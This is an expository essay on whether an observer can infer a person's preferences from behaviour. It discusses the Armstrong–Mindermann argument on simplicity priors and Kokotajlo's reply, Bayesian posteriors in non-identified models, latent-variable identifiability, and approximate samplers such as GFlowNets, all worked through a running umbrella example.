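| 1 | 2 to 1 |
| 10 | 1,024 to 1 |
| 30 | About 1.1 billion to 1 |
| 100 | About 1.3 × 10³⁰ to 1 |

The 30 bits in the example above are very little data, slightly less than a computer needs to store the word "rain", but they allow odds of a billion to one.

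How much the propositions establish therefore depends on the size of *c*. If *c* is 2 or 3 bits, a simplicity prior can't favour any pair over the degenerate ones by more than 8 to 1, and Occam's razor clearly fails. If *c* is 100 bits, the propositions are compatible with a simplicity prior that gives the sensible pair a probability near 1 and with one that gives it a probability near 0, because *c* limits how much more complex the degenerate pairs can be than the simplest pair but doesn't determine which pair is simplest.

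One of the NeurIPS reviewers of Armstrong and Mindermann's paper asked for an upper limit on the constant *c*, which could be large because it has to satisfy several inequalities at once. The draft contained a theorem that ranked the degenerate pairs among the simplest thousandth of a collection of compatible pairs, but only if the collection had more than 2^(ℓ + 4*c* + 10) members, where ℓ is the length of the shortest program for the policy. Raising *c* by 10 bits makes the required collection about a trillion times larger.

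A large *c* helps less against the reversal. Reversing a pair twice gives back the original, so which of the two counts as the altered version depends on the language. The person who acts on their likes may be slightly shorter to describe in a language with a built-in command for picking the largest number, and the perverse person may be shorter in one that only has a command for picking the smallest. With a *c* of 16 bits, the choice of commands could move the odds anywhere from 65,536 to 1 for the sensible pair to 65,536 to 1 against it, even though that choice isn't evidence about whether people like getting wet.

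### Whether the sensible pair is more complex

Whether simplicity picks out the right split depends on how close the sensible pair is to the minimum complexity. Armstrong and Mindermann's Conjecture 9 is that it is not close. If they are right, a simplicity prior would favour the degenerate pairs, perhaps overwhelmingly. They give three reasons for the conjecture, and the AI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo published a reply to all three in 2019.

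One reason to doubt that simplicity picks out the sensible pair is that this pair is complicated, because it has to describe forgetfulness, short-sightedness and hundreds of other failings. Kokotajlo replies that this argument is incomplete, because human behaviour is itself complicated, so every pair compatible with it is too. Completing the argument requires showing that the sensible pair is longer than the shortest program that produces the same behaviour.

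Another ground is that the sensible pair contains more information than the policy. The draft makes this precise with a function that gives, for each situation, the immediate reward of what the person does minus the highest immediate reward available. For each degenerate pair, this function has the same value in every situation, either 0 or −1. For the sensible pair, its values form a long, irregular list that reflects both the person's mistakes and the sacrifices they make for later benefits. Since the sensible pair produces both the policy and this list, it must be at least about as complex as the two together.

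Armstrong and Mindermann proved this only by assuming that the catalogue remains complex for someone who already has the policy. The NeurIPS reviewer objected that they had not justified this assumption, but accepted it after reading their explanation. The published paper more accurately presents the claim as a conjecture.

Armstrong later restated the paper's argument in these terms in *Preferences and biases, the information argument* (2021), suggesting that this version might be simpler. A companion post, *Toy model of preference, bias, and extra information* (2021), illustrates it with an auction. A bidder offers €40 for milk chocolate and €30 for dark, but offers €10 more if the auctioneer has just mentioned the number 60 and €10 less if the number was 0. The bidder may prefer milk chocolate and be biased by the numbers, or may prefer milk chocolate and enjoy naming prices close to numbers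 they have just heard. Or they may prefer dark chocolate, but bid €10 less for it because the auctioneer calls it "sour" and €10 more for the milk chocolate because the auctioneer calls it "sweet". Combining these preferences and influences gives six explanations of the same bids, so singling one out takes log₂ 6, or about 2.6, bits of information beyond the policy.

The arithmetic is right, but it applies to all six explanations, including any degenerate ones. Kokotajlo makes the same point in general, that every way of producing a policy contains more information than the policy because it is one way among many. That doesn't make every way longer than the shortest program for the policy, since that program is also one of the ways.

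A standard rule about complexity, which *Kolmogorov Complexity, Solomonoff Induction, and the Philosophical Limits of Aligned AGI* states, shows what the disagreement comes down to. Because a compatible pair determines the policy, the rule implies

K(pair) ≈ K(policy) + K(pair | policy)

The last term is the length of the shortest instructions for constructing the pair from the policy, and the error is on the order of the logarithm of the total. The instructions for the indifferent pair take a single line. How long are they for the sensible pair?

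Kokotajlo's hypothesis is that the sensible pair is the simplest way of generating the policy. If so, the instructions for getting that pair from the policy are also short. They can be "find the shortest program for this policy and separate its two parts", with a note of the program's length. No algorithm can carry out that search in general, but K measures only the length of the instructions. A degenerate pair would then have to contain the sensible pair. Its reward function might be "1 for whatever the policy does", but the shortest way to specify "the policy" would be to run the sensible procedure on the sensible reward function. The degenerate pair would therefore be the sensible pair plus some extra code, and would have a lower prior probability.

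This also weakens the remaining argument for the conjecture, that economists and philosophers have tried for generations to separate human desires from human errors without finding a simple method. Armstrong repeated in the comments on Kokotajlo's reply that this failure is evidence. It is some evidence, but people often fail to find short programs that exist, and no general procedure could have led them to this one.

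Kokotajlo therefore shows that the conjecture is unproved, though it still seems likely to be true. His hypothesis requires the most compact description of a human being to divide exactly where people distinguish wanting something from making a mistake, and there is no reason to expect evolution to have produced a division there. A commenter on his post said they would be astonished if people had a reward function in their heads that drove their behaviour. Kokotajlo expects that the simplest account of a person will have many components, and that people could disagree about which ones count as values.

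If there is no such join, the instructions have to specify where to draw the line. These instructions might be short. A policy covers every situation, including one in which somebody asks the person what they want and which of their habits they regret, so a program could put those questions to the policy and build the pair from the answers. But it would have to specify the questions and how to interpret the replies. If that took only 100 bits (about a dozen characters of text) more than packaging a degenerate pair, the odds against the sensible pair would be about 10³⁰ to 1.

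So the conjecture is a problem for a simplicity prior even if the list of human biases isn't huge. The same calculation shows that such a prior would rarely leave a machine undecided between the sensible pair and the degenerate ones, because a difference of a few dozen bits in either direction would make it practically certain. If the degenerate pairs are simpler, as seems likelier, the machine would conclude with that certainty that the person wants nothing, or wants exactly whatever they do.

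### The parallel with physics

Kokotajlo's broader objection is that if the argument defeated Occam's razor for human preferences, it would defeat it for physics too. Physicists explain the history of the universe by initial conditions and laws that turn those conditions into everything that follows. This split also has degenerate versions. The initial conditions could be empty and the laws could list every event in history, or the initial conditions could be the whole of history and the laws could do nothing. Each version needs only a short addition to the simplest program that generates history, which is the same feature the argument relies on in the case of human preferences.

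Several commenters answered that physicists mainly want predictions, and the degenerate versions predict as well as the real laws. Kokotajlo replied that scientists also need to work out what would have happened if events had gone differently. Laws that merely list events lead to the dangerous conclusion that history would have gone on unchanged even if somebody had posted the nuclear launch codes on the internet.

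The better reply is that physicists can test the split between laws and initial conditions, by setting up new initial conditions and checking whether the same laws predict what happens. As one commenter pointed out, the laws of physics apply over and over to different states of the world, whereas a person's decision procedure applies to one reward function, which nobody observes. Nobody can give a person a new reward function, keep their decision procedure fixed, and confirm that only the reward function changed.

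Studying many people doesn't make up for this, because the greedy account still fits the pooled data, and its extra length is about the same for a thousand people as for one. A sensible account can describe the shared procedure once and then needs only a short reward function for each person. A greedy account can also describe that procedure once, then reward each person for doing whatever the procedure would choose given the reward function the sensible account assigns them.

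Kokotajlo applies the parallel to the reversal too. He argues that any theory has a twisted version in which two changes cancel out, so if the reversal were a problem for Occam's razor, the razor would be useless everywhere. He is right that such twists always exist, but they do no harm in physics because physicists use the whole theory, which gives the same predictions with or without the twist. A machine built to help someone uses the reward function without the procedure, so the minus signs no longer cancel.

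The commenter who doubted that people have reward functions in their heads also argued that there must be a great many splits of roughly the same complexity as the right one, so the chance that the right one is the simplest is close to zero. Kokotajlo objected that "similar" is not "the same", because a theory with a pointless twist is always longer than the theory without it. He is right about any single twist, but the weights of the twisted theories add up. A thousand twisted theories, each 10 bits longer than the untwisted one, together have 1,000/1,024 of its weight, or about 98%.

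Kokotajlo's most persuasive example is someone who says they care about the poor, but gives little, conspicuously, and to ineffective charities. Supposing that this person wants others, and themselves, to believe that they care is much simpler than maintaining that they do care and explaining each of these facts separately. Many people would accept the simpler explanation, using something like Occam's razor to infer a desire. But they would already be assuming that the donor is fairly competent at getting what they want, so they would be using simplicity only to choose between two reward functions. Without that assumption, an even simpler explanation might be that the donor wants nothing and gives out of routine.

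### Counting running time

Kokotajlo suggests that a prior might also penalise slow programs, because brains are finite and have to work quickly. This penalty seems to count against the greedy pair. The greedy procedure finds the action with the highest reward by evaluating every action, and each evaluation runs the whole policy. With four actions, it takes four times as long as the policy alone.

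In an appendix, Armstrong and Mindermann consider two measures of this kind. One adds the logarithm of the running time to the length of the program, so a fourfold slowdown adds only 2 bits. The other adds the running time itself. If the policy takes a million steps, the greedy pair then gets a penalty of about three million, which would eliminate it. They avoid this by letting the procedure read the source code of the reward function. If the code has the form "1 for whatever this policy does", the procedure runs the policy once and copies the answer.

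That procedure is rather contrived, but the argument doesn't depend on it. The indifferent pair runs the policy once without evaluating the reward function, so it is about as fast as any program that produces the behaviour. A penalty on running time therefore leaves at least one degenerate pair close to the minimum.

The appendix also considers simpler fixes. Limiting only the complexity of the reward function still allows the indifferent pair, whose reward function is zero, and limiting only the complexity of the procedure still allows the greedy pair. Requiring the reward function and the procedure to be about equally complex excludes both pairs, but allows one that is indifferent in some situations and greedy in the rest. Armstrong commented on Kokotajlo's post that about two bits of information are enough to rule out the three standard degenerate pairs. He worries about the many nearly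 degenerate pairs that remain, because each takes more information to exclude, until the observer has in effect specified the sensible pair by hand.

### A prior over complete mechanisms

A more promising idea is that the observer could assign probabilities to complete mechanisms rather than to pairs. One such mechanism is a brain, with its wiring and the history of learning that shaped it. A mechanism must fit anatomy, brain recordings and what biologists know about development as well as behaviour, so a "brain" that is just a rule to follow the observed policy fails immediately.

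Armstrong's *Learning human preferences* (2020) supports half of this proposal. The post distinguishes three things one could know about an agent: what it does in every situation, how it works inside, and which parts of it are beliefs, preferences and so on. Armstrong considers simplicity a very effective guide for inferring inner workings from behaviour. It can still mislead if behaviour is the only evidence. Kokotajlo imagines a universe with simple laws whose inhabitants write out a particular person's policy in flaming letters. The shortest program for that person's behaviour might be one that runs this universe until the letters appear and then reads them, though it would be very slow and would not resemble a brain.

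Simplicity is of little use for the remaining step, labelling the inner workings. An observer with a complete wiring diagram of the brain could swap the labels "beliefs" and "preferences" without changing any arrows. The observer could also attach these labels to two wires that merely pass signals along, and call the rest of the brain the "action selector". This second labelling is simpler than a sensible one because it doesn't require any boundaries within the brain, and it amounts to the indifferent pair again.

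A commenter objected that useful divisions also make a description shorter. For example, hockey teams switch ends after the first period. A description that separates what a team is trying to do from how it plays can account for the switch by changing one item, whereas a description of the players' movements alone would have to be rewritten. A compact model of people might contain goals for the same reason. This is a good argument for including goals in a predictive model, and researchers can investigate whether brains really divide up this way. But it doesn't establish whether the team wants to win or lose, because the switch also takes only one change if the model describes a team that wants to lose and pursues the opposite of what it wants.

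Knowing the mechanism can still narrow the possibilities a great deal. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of Alice, who is playing poker against Bob and holds a full house. Only one possible hand of Bob's would beat hers, but he has been betting very confidently. She calls, matching his bet so that both reveal their cards. She may want the money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him, and have concluded from his confidence that he has the better hand. She calls either way, but the calculation differs. If she wants the money, she estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above one half, whereas if she wants to flatter Bob, she estimates it from his manner and calls if it is below one half.

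Armstrong and Mindermann warn that this works only if a variable labelled "chance of winning" really represents the chance of winning. An observer could test this by checking over many hands whether the variable is high when Alice goes on to win. If it is, and she calls when it is high, the observer knows what she expects and how she acts on it. To conclude that she wants to win, the observer still has to assume that people tend to act towards what they want. The mechanism doesn't need to contain anything labelled "money is good", and the program that Armstrong and Mindermann print for Alice has no such label. Another commenter on *Learning human preferences* raised the general possibility that preferences are something onlookers calculate from the parts of a mechanism, rather than one of the parts.

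In *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance*, Armstrong accepts something close to that. He builds on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance", which means predicting an object's behaviour by treating it as a rational agent. Armstrong's version treats the object as having preferences that it may pursue badly. Two people could take this stance towards the same brain, agree about every neuron, and still disagree about which of its habits are mistakes.

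Suppose someone carries an umbrella because a parent praised them for it years ago, and the praise strengthened the habit. An observer with the right prior over mechanisms could learn the complete mechanism behind the habit. They could then predict that the person will carry the umbrella tomorrow, and infer that the person would have dropped the habit if the parent had laughed at it. But the observer still wouldn't know whether the person wants to stay dry, wants approval, or wants neither and would be glad to be rid of the umbrella. A friend deciding whether to offer the person a lift would need to know this.

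## What a Bayesian posterior does when the data cannot decide

An observer who can't tell which explanation of the umbrella is right can still give each one a probability and update those probabilities by Bayes' rule each morning. If several explanations fit equally well, the posterior stays spread over them however long the record gets, but only if the prior was spread over them to begin with.

### Posterior odds between equivalent explanations

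For two hypotheses H₁ and H₂, Bayes' rule gives

P(H₁|data) / P(H₂|data) = [P(data|H₁) / P(data|H₂)] × [P(H₁) / P(H₂)]

Observationally equivalent hypotheses give the same probability to any data of the kind in question, so their likelihood ratio is always 1. The posterior odds therefore equal the prior odds, however much of that data we collect.

Suppose an observer gives readings 1 to 4 of the umbrella example prior probabilities of 0.40, 0.30, 0.25 and 0.05, and then records 10,000 mornings. The person takes the umbrella on 7,300 of them. Each reading gives every "take" a probability of 0.731 and every "leave" a probability of 0.269, so Bayes' rule multiplies all four priors by the same tiny number. That number cancels when the results are rescaled to add up to one, and the posterior is again 0.40, 0.30, 0.25 and 0.05.

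The same data are strong evidence against a reading that predicts the wrong policy. The fifth reading, in which the umbrella is heavier, predicts that the person takes the umbrella half the time. Suppose the observer gives this reading a prior of 0.50 and divides the remaining 0.50 among the other four in the same proportions as before.

| Reading | Predicted share of mornings with umbrella | Prior | After 10 mornings, 7 with umbrella | After 10,000 mornings, 7,300 with umbrella |
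|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73.1% | 0.200 | 0.276 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 73.1% | 0.150 | 0.207 | 0.30 |
| 3 | 73.1% | 0.125 | 0.172 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 73.1% | 0.025 | 0.034 | 0.05 |
| 5 | 50% | 0.500 | 0.310 | About 10⁻⁴⁷⁷ |

As the probability of the fifth reading falls, the probabilities of the first four rise and stay in the ratio 8 to 6 to 5 to 1. At the end the observer is 95% sure that the person dislikes getting wet. A second observer who began with 0.95 on reading 4 would end up 95% sure that the person enjoys it. The two observers will never agree, even though they have the same evidence and handle it correctly. They are an exception to the reassurance Bayesians often give critics, that people with different priors come to agree as evidence accumulates.

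### What the data update and what they leave alone

Most models have a continuum of explanations, so it helps to split the unknowns into two parts. Gustafson (2009), in *What are the limits of posterior distributions arising from nonidentified models*, writes φ for the part that fully determines the distribution of the data and ψ for whatever remains. In the umbrella example φ is *b*(*qL* − *c*), and ψ can be *b*, *q* and *L*, since *c* then follows. For a given φ, Bayes' rule says

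p(ψ|φ, data) = p(data|φ, ψ) · p(ψ|φ) / p(data|φ)

The distribution of the data depends only on φ, so p(data|φ, ψ) equals p(data|φ). They cancel, leaving

p(ψ|φ, data) = p(ψ|φ)

The data do narrow the estimate of φ. After the 10,000 mornings it is 0.99, give or take 0.05, and with unlimited data it would converge to the true value φ₀. The observer's beliefs about ψ would then converge to p(ψ|φ₀), which is what they would have believed at the start if told that the person takes the umbrella on 73.1% of mornings.

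In the limit of infinite data, the posterior divides its probability among the explanations that fit in the same proportions as the prior did, even if those explanations are incompatible. If the prior strongly favours one of them, so does the posterior. Simplicity priors usually favour one this strongly, because a difference of a few dozen bits in description length is enough for near-certainty. A narrow posterior therefore does not show that the data resolved the ambiguity.

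To forecast tomorrow's choice, the observer averages the predictions of all the readings, weighted by the posterior. Each reading predicts 73.1%, so the average is 73.1% whatever the weights. If conditions change, the readings may make different predictions.

Some models don't divide neatly into φ and ψ. Gustafson considers two imperfect tests for a disease, given to people in three populations. There are nine unknowns: the three rates of disease, four error rates, and two numbers for how far the tests tend to err together. Hanson and Johnson proved in 2005 that these unknowns aren't identifiable, even though the results supply nine independent frequencies. Since there are as many frequencies as unknowns, no component is left over to serve as ψ. The limiting posterior is still the prior restricted to the combinations that produce the observed frequencies, and Gustafson gives an algorithm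 for sampling from it.

Dennis Lindley remarked in 1971 that unidentifiability causes "no real difficulty" for Bayesians. Florens and Simoni (2021), in *Revisiting identification concepts in Bayesian analysis*, defend a version of this, on the grounds that a posterior always exists if the prior is *proper*, meaning that its probabilities add up to one. Poirier (1998), in *Revising Beliefs in Nonidentified Models*, agrees but adds that there is "no Bayesian free lunch", because some quantities have exactly the same distribution before and after the data. When the observer considers only readings 1 to 4, one such quantity is which reading is right. Lindley is correct that the calculation still works, but whether its answer is useful depends on where the prior came from.

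### Why the data can seem to settle more than they do

An observer's opinion about ψ often changes, sometimes by a lot. Suppose *b* = 1 and *c* = 1 are known. The person puts the chance of rain at either 0.2 or 0.5, and the observer thinks these equally likely. The observer also thinks the person's dislike of getting wet is either 4, with probability 0.7, or 10, with probability 0.3, whatever the person believes about rain.

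| Believed chance of rain, *q* | Dislike of rain, *L* | Prior | Predicted share of mornings with umbrella | Posterior after a long record at 73.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4 | 0.35 | 73.1% | 0.70 |
| 0.2 | 10 | 0.15 | 73.1% | 0.30 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 0.15 | 98.2% | 0 |
| 0.2 | 4 | 0.35 | 45.0% | 0 |

The probability that the person believes in a 50% chance of rain has risen from 0.5 to 0.7, but the person's behaviour does not itself favour that belief. It ruled out two of the four combinations and left both beliefs possible. The odds between them are now 7 to 3 because those were the observer's initial odds on *L*. If the observer had instead started with odds of 7 to 3 in favour of a dislike of 10, the same mornings would have lowered the probability from 0.5 to 0.3. In either case, more mornings would not change the probability further.

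This happens because *q* and φ are not independent under the prior, even though *q* and *L* are. Florens and Simoni, following Poirier, distinguish data that are uninformative about ψ once φ is fixed from data that are uninformative about ψ overall. Data of the first kind can still change the overall distribution of ψ if the prior makes ψ depend on φ, because learning φ then changes what we believe about ψ. Gustafson finds that sensible priors very often create such dependence, and that limiting posteriors in the models he has studied tend to be narrower than one might expect.

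In the extreme case, the prior fixes everything except one number, as it did for the observer who took the rewards and *b* as known and solved for *q*. The posterior then has no spread. Florens and Simoni call this kind of identification "completely artificial" in models with finitely many parameters. They find less artificial cases in some models with infinitely many parameters. In those cases, the unidentified number describes how individuals vary, and the data can reveal that whole pattern of variation.

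A prior that looks neutral can affect the posterior as much as one that openly favours certain values. Suppose we know that *q* = 0.5 and *b* = 1, so we can learn only that 0.5*L* − *c* = 1 from the record. A prior that gives equal weight to every value of *L* and *c*, however large, does not add up to one. Neither does the resulting posterior, because infinitely many combinations of *L* and *c* fit equally well. *Problematic Posteriors*, part of the documentation for the statistics program Stan, recommends proper priors, which do add up to one, as the general cure. One of its examples uses standard normal priors, which are bell curves centred on zero with a standard deviation of 1.

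With that default prior, the most probable values are *L* = 0.4 and *c* = −0.8. The observer began with a 50% probability that the person likes carrying an umbrella and is now 96% sure of it. Reading 1, with *L* = 4 and *c* = 1, fits the record just as well, but the prior makes it improbable because a dislike of 4 is four standard deviations from the prior's centre. The prior lets the program run and return an answer, but those who chose it as a default did not intend it to express a view about whether people like carrying umbrellas.

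### Intervals inside the identification region

The *identification region* of a partially identified quantity is the range of values that unlimited data leave open. Suppose *b* and *c* are still 1 and *L* can be anything from 1 to 20. The record fixes *qL* at 2. Because the dislike *L* is at most 20, the belief *q* must be at least 0.1, and its identification region runs from 0.1 to 1.

A non-Bayesian would report that region, while a Bayesian also reports which parts of it are more probable. If all values of *q* from 0 to 1 and all values of *L* are equally likely under the prior, the limiting posterior density of *q* is proportional to 1/*q*, which favours low beliefs. The shortest interval that contains 90% of this posterior runs from 0.1 to 0.79. If the person thinks the chance of rain is 0.9 and has a dislike of 2.2, this interval will exclude the true value of *q* in every long record.

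Moon and Schorfheide (2012), in *Bayesian and Frequentist Inference in Partially Identified Models*, analysed this gap between Bayesian intervals and ordinary confidence intervals. With large samples, the Bayesian interval lies strictly inside the identification region. An ordinary 90% confidence interval must contain the true value in at least 90% of samples wherever that value lies, so it can't leave out the upper end of the region.

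In *Bayesian Inference in Partially Identified Models*, Gustafson (2011) tested whether the shape of the posterior inside the region is useful. The test used medical trials in which some patients ignore their instructions. Some always take the treatment, so we never see how they would do without it. Others never take it, so we never see how they would do with it. If 40% of patients are like this and the outcome is recovery or no recovery, the average effect of the treatment is known only to within an interval 0.4 wide.

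Gustafson simulated 10,000 trials from a prior and compared summaries of what unlimited data would reveal. The best distribution based on the interval alone typically gave the true effect about 15% more density than the original prior truncated to the interval. Using all the data added another 2.4%, because trials with the same interval can still differ in how many patients always take the treatment and how many never do. The posterior's shape within the interval therefore contains useful information. However, Gustafson scored the summaries on cases drawn from the same prior that produced them, and he says that anyone who judges performance by averaging over a prior gains a lot by using that prior. The test therefore measures the benefit of using a correct prior, but gives no reason to trust a particular one.

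### Reporting the range over all priors

An observer who distrusts their own prior for ψ given φ can consider every possible one. In *Robust Bayesian Inference for Set-Identified Models*, Giacomini and Kitagawa (2020) call p(φ) the revisable part of the prior and p(ψ|φ) the unrevisable part. They keep a single prior for φ, allow every possible prior for ψ given φ, and report the lowest and highest posterior probabilities of each claim. The lowest is the posterior probability that φ takes a value for which the claim is true everywhere in the identification region, and the highest is the posterior probability that φ takes a value for which it is true somewhere in that region.

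The table applies this to the last umbrella example after a long record. The second column uses the earlier prior, and the third uses one in which the dislike is equally likely to be between 1 and 2, between 2 and 4, or between 4 and 8.

| Claim about the believed chance of rain | All values of *L* equally likely | All doublings of *L* equally likely | Range over all priors |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 0.09 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
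| Below 0.5 | 70% | 44% | 0% to 100% |
| Below 0.2 | 30% | 11% | 0% to 100% |

Either prior might seem neutral, but they lead to different conclusions about whether the person probably thinks the chance of rain is below 50%. The last column shows which of these claims depend on the choice of prior.

Giacomini and Kitagawa applied the method to a standard model of monetary policy. When they assumed only the direction of certain effects, as many economists do, the data narrowed the answer very little, and the usual Bayesian results came largely from the part of the prior that the data cannot revise. Every 90% region they report contains zero, so the policy could still have had no effect. Assuming that some effects are exactly zero made the results less sensitive to the prior.

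But the range can be useless. For the claim that the person dislikes getting wet, it is 0% to 100% when *b*, *q*, *L* and *c* are all unknown, and more data will not narrow it. Decisions are also affected. *Evidence-Based Policy Choice in Macroeconomics* (2026) points out that an ordinary Bayesian decision depends on the part of the prior that data cannot revise, even with unlimited data, and considers rules that guard against the worst prior instead. For a helper unsure whether reading 1 or reading 4 is right, minimising the worst-case regret again means tossing a coin over the umbrella, which most people would find absurdly cautious.

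In *Estimation under Ambiguity*, Giacomini, Kitagawa and Uhlig (2019) propose a compromise between using a single prior and allowing every prior. For example, the helper might allow any prior that gives the perverse reading a probability of at most 10%. The probability that the person dislikes getting wet is then at least 90%, and handing over the umbrella is clearly right. The 10% limit is still an assumption that no record of mornings could correct, but it is explicit and weaker than assuming an exact probability.

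### Hidden causes in general

Statisticians face the same problem whenever they try to infer several hidden causes from their combined effects, and they know a good deal about how to solve it.

Suppose a psychologist thinks that two independent traits, A and B, determine pupils' scores in reading and arithmetic, and that each score is a weighted sum of the traits. If both traits follow bell curves with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the psychologist can't identify them from the scores, because (A + B)/√2 and (A − B)/√2 also follow independent bell curves with the same mean and spread, and they explain the scores equally well. *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models* (Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti, 2023) describes how other distributions remove this ambiguity. For example, if A and B are spread evenly between −1 and 1, their sum and difference are not independent,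 because the sum can reach 2 only when the difference is 0. The psychologist can therefore rule out the sum and difference as the two traits.

This solution fails if the traits can combine in any smooth way. *Foundations of Independent Component Analysis* (Forré, 2026) explains this result, which Hyvärinen and Pajunen published in 1999. Suppose the first "trait" is a pupil's rank in reading, and the second is their rank in arithmetic among pupils with the same reading score. The two are independent because the arithmetic ranks cover the same range evenly at every reading score, and together they reproduce both scores exactly. Starting with arithmetic gives a different pair that works equally well. Shuffling either pair while keeping the ranks evenly spread gives infinitely many more.

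Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) proved a related theorem in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*. It concerns neural networks meant to find the separate factors behind images, such as an object's shape and position. For any model with two or more independent latent variables, there are infinitely many others that give the images the same distribution but mix the factors completely, so that changing one old variable changes all the new ones. The construction resembles the relabelled reward functions that pooling data from many people could not rule out. The mixed variables contain all the original information, but it would be a mistake to interpret any one of them as "position".

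The theorem concerns arbitrary models, but Locatello and colleagues stress that real data might have structure that a well-chosen method could exploit. To look for such structure, they trained more than 12,000 networks using six methods on seven image datasets. Random starting values and tuning settings seemed to matter more than the choice of method. They found no reliable way to pick the good networks without labels for the true factors.

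Researchers have since found several kinds of structure that make the hidden causes identifiable. The main one, Forré explains, is an additional observed variable, such as the time or the experimental condition. The hidden causes must be independent within each condition and vary enough between conditions, while the way they produce the observations stays fixed. If the psychologist tests pupils from many school years, and the two traits develop differently with age, most of the false pairs no longer fit the data. Another approach restricts how causes produce effects. *Diverse Influence Component Analysis* (2025) describes methods that assume each observation depends on only a few of the hidden causes. *DSReg* (2026) surveys these results and finds that they all rely on structure from outside the learning objective.

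Even when they succeed, the methods with an additional variable recover the causes only up to their order and a separate transformation of each one, and reversing a scale is such a transformation. The linear method also leaves signs undetermined. A system could therefore isolate a variable for how someone feels about rain and still have no basis for deciding which end of it means "likes".

### Approximations that hide the spread

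The exact posterior is easy to work out with four readings. Large models have too many hypotheses for that, so researchers approximate, and the approximation may lose some of the spread of probability across hypotheses that the exact posterior would have kept.

The crudest approximation is to keep only the most probable hypothesis. In the umbrella example that is reading 1, which is probably wrong under the observer's own posterior, since its probability is only 0.40, but looks like a finding when reported alone. A method that maximises only the fit has four equally good answers, and its starting point determines which one it returns.

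*Variational inference* replaces the posterior with the closest member of a simple family, such as a single bell curve. The usual measure of closeness penalises a curve heavily for covering regions where the posterior is almost zero, but only lightly for missing regions where the posterior is substantial. Suppose the posterior for the choice consistency *b* puts 95% on positive values and 5% on negative ones. A curve that fits the positive values perfectly but leaves out the negative ones has a penalty of ln(1/0.95), or about 0.05. A curve wide enough to cover both would also cover values near *b* = 0, where the person would be tossing a coin, which the 10,000 mornings make almost impossible. The best single curve therefore sits on the positive side and gives the perverse readings practically no weight.

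Other methods draw samples. A *Markov chain Monte Carlo* sampler moves among hypotheses, usually in small steps, and in the long run visits each region in proportion to its posterior probability, but this can take a very long time. To get from reading 1, with *b* = 1, to reading 4, with *b* = −1, small steps have to pass through *b* = 0. After 10,000 mornings, hypotheses there are about 10⁴⁷⁷ times less probable than the ones on either side, so the sampler will never get across. Its samples will show complete certainty that the person dislikes rain if it started at reading 1, or that they enjoy it if it started at reading 4. This failure is called *mode collapse*, because the samples come from one peak, or mode, of the posterior and miss the others. More data make it worse by deepening the valley between the peaks.

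Unidentified models are not always hard to sample. Florens and Simoni advise against adding restrictions just to make a model identifiable, because samplers often move more freely without them. This is plausible for readings 1, 2 and 3, which lie on a connected ridge of equally good hypotheses. For the separate peak, a programmer can add a step that reverses the signs of *b*, *L* and *c* together, but only if they know the peak exists. The step leaves *b*(*qL* − *c*) unchanged, so the sampler can jump between the ridge and the peak and spend the right share of its time on each.

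### Training a sampler to match the posterior

A newer approach trains a neural network to produce hypotheses with probabilities proportional to their posterior. The best-known examples are *generative flow networks*, or GFlowNets, which Emmanuel Bengio and colleagues introduced in 2021. The network builds a hypothesis in stages, perhaps choosing the sign of *b* first and then the sizes of *q*, *L* and *c*. Let g(h) be its probability of producing hypothesis h, and let w(h) be the prior of h times its likelihood. In a simple version, where each hypothesis can arise in only one way, training adjusts the network and a constant Z to reduce the error

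[log(Z · g(h)) − log w(h)]²

If the error is zero for every hypothesis, then g(h) = w(h)/Z, which is the exact posterior. This objective penalises the network for producing reading 1 more than 40% of the time, whereas an ordinary search for the best hypothesis would reward it for producing reading 1 every time.

The guarantee holds only if the error is zero on every hypothesis, but training can measure the error only on hypotheses that it tries. Suppose a network produces readings 1, 2 and 3 with probabilities of 0.421, 0.316 and 0.263 and never produces reading 4. The three probabilities are in the correct proportions, so if Z settles at 95% of its proper value, the error on each of these readings is zero. Training on these readings alone would not reveal that reading 4 is missing, although trying it once would produce a huge error. The network can also be trained on hypotheses that it did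 not produce itself, such as random guesses or old samples, and these can supply the missing readings.

Experiments confirm that the method can work on small problems. In 2022 Deleu and colleagues trained a GFlowNet to sample causal diagrams, many of which are observationally equivalent. Five variables allow 29,281 possible diagrams, few enough to calculate the exact posterior, and the network's estimates closely matched it. This is good evidence that the objective keeps probability spread across the possibilities when training covers them, but weak evidence about models of people, where nobody can list the hypotheses and a count of the modes a sampler found leaves out those it missed.

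The prior-odds result does offer a check that works at any scale. One can reverse both the decision procedure and the reward function in an explanation that the network often produces, then calculate the network's probability of producing the reversed version. The two versions fit the data equally well, so their probabilities should have the same ratio as their priors. If the prior gave the reversed version one-eighth of the original's weight, as with readings 4 and 1, but the network gives it a billionth of the original's probability, the extra confidence in the original came from the approximation.

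## Predictions on which equally good explanations disagree

A posterior spread over the four umbrella readings does not make forecasts worse while conditions stay the same, because every reading predicts 73.1%. The spread matters when conditions change or when somebody wants to help the person.

### Two changes to the umbrella example

Suppose the person sees rain and now considers it certain, so *q* = 1 in every reading. Alternatively, suppose carrying the umbrella becomes one unit more burdensome, so *qL* − *c* falls by 1 in readings 1 to 3. Reading 4 reverses all the likes and dislikes of reading 1, so there the change makes the umbrella one unit more enjoyable to carry.

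| Reading | Posterior | Ordinary morning | Certain rain | Burden of carrying rises by 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 73.1% | 95.3% | 50% |
| 2 | 0.30 | 73.1% | Over 99.9% | 50% |
| 3 | 0.25 | 73.1% | 98.2% | 26.9% |
| 4 | 0.05 | 73.1% | 95.3% | 50% |
| Average | | 73.1% | 97.4% | 44.2% |

An observer who averages over the posterior forecasts 44.2% for the more burdensome umbrella, although no reading predicts that figure.

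Making rain certain is a better experiment than adding one unit of burden, because certain rain means *q* = 1 under every reading, whereas "one unit" of burden has no fixed physical meaning. For example, a brick in the umbrella might add 1 to *c* in reading 1 but only 0.5 in reading 3, where each unit has twice as much effect on behaviour. Both readings would then predict 50%.

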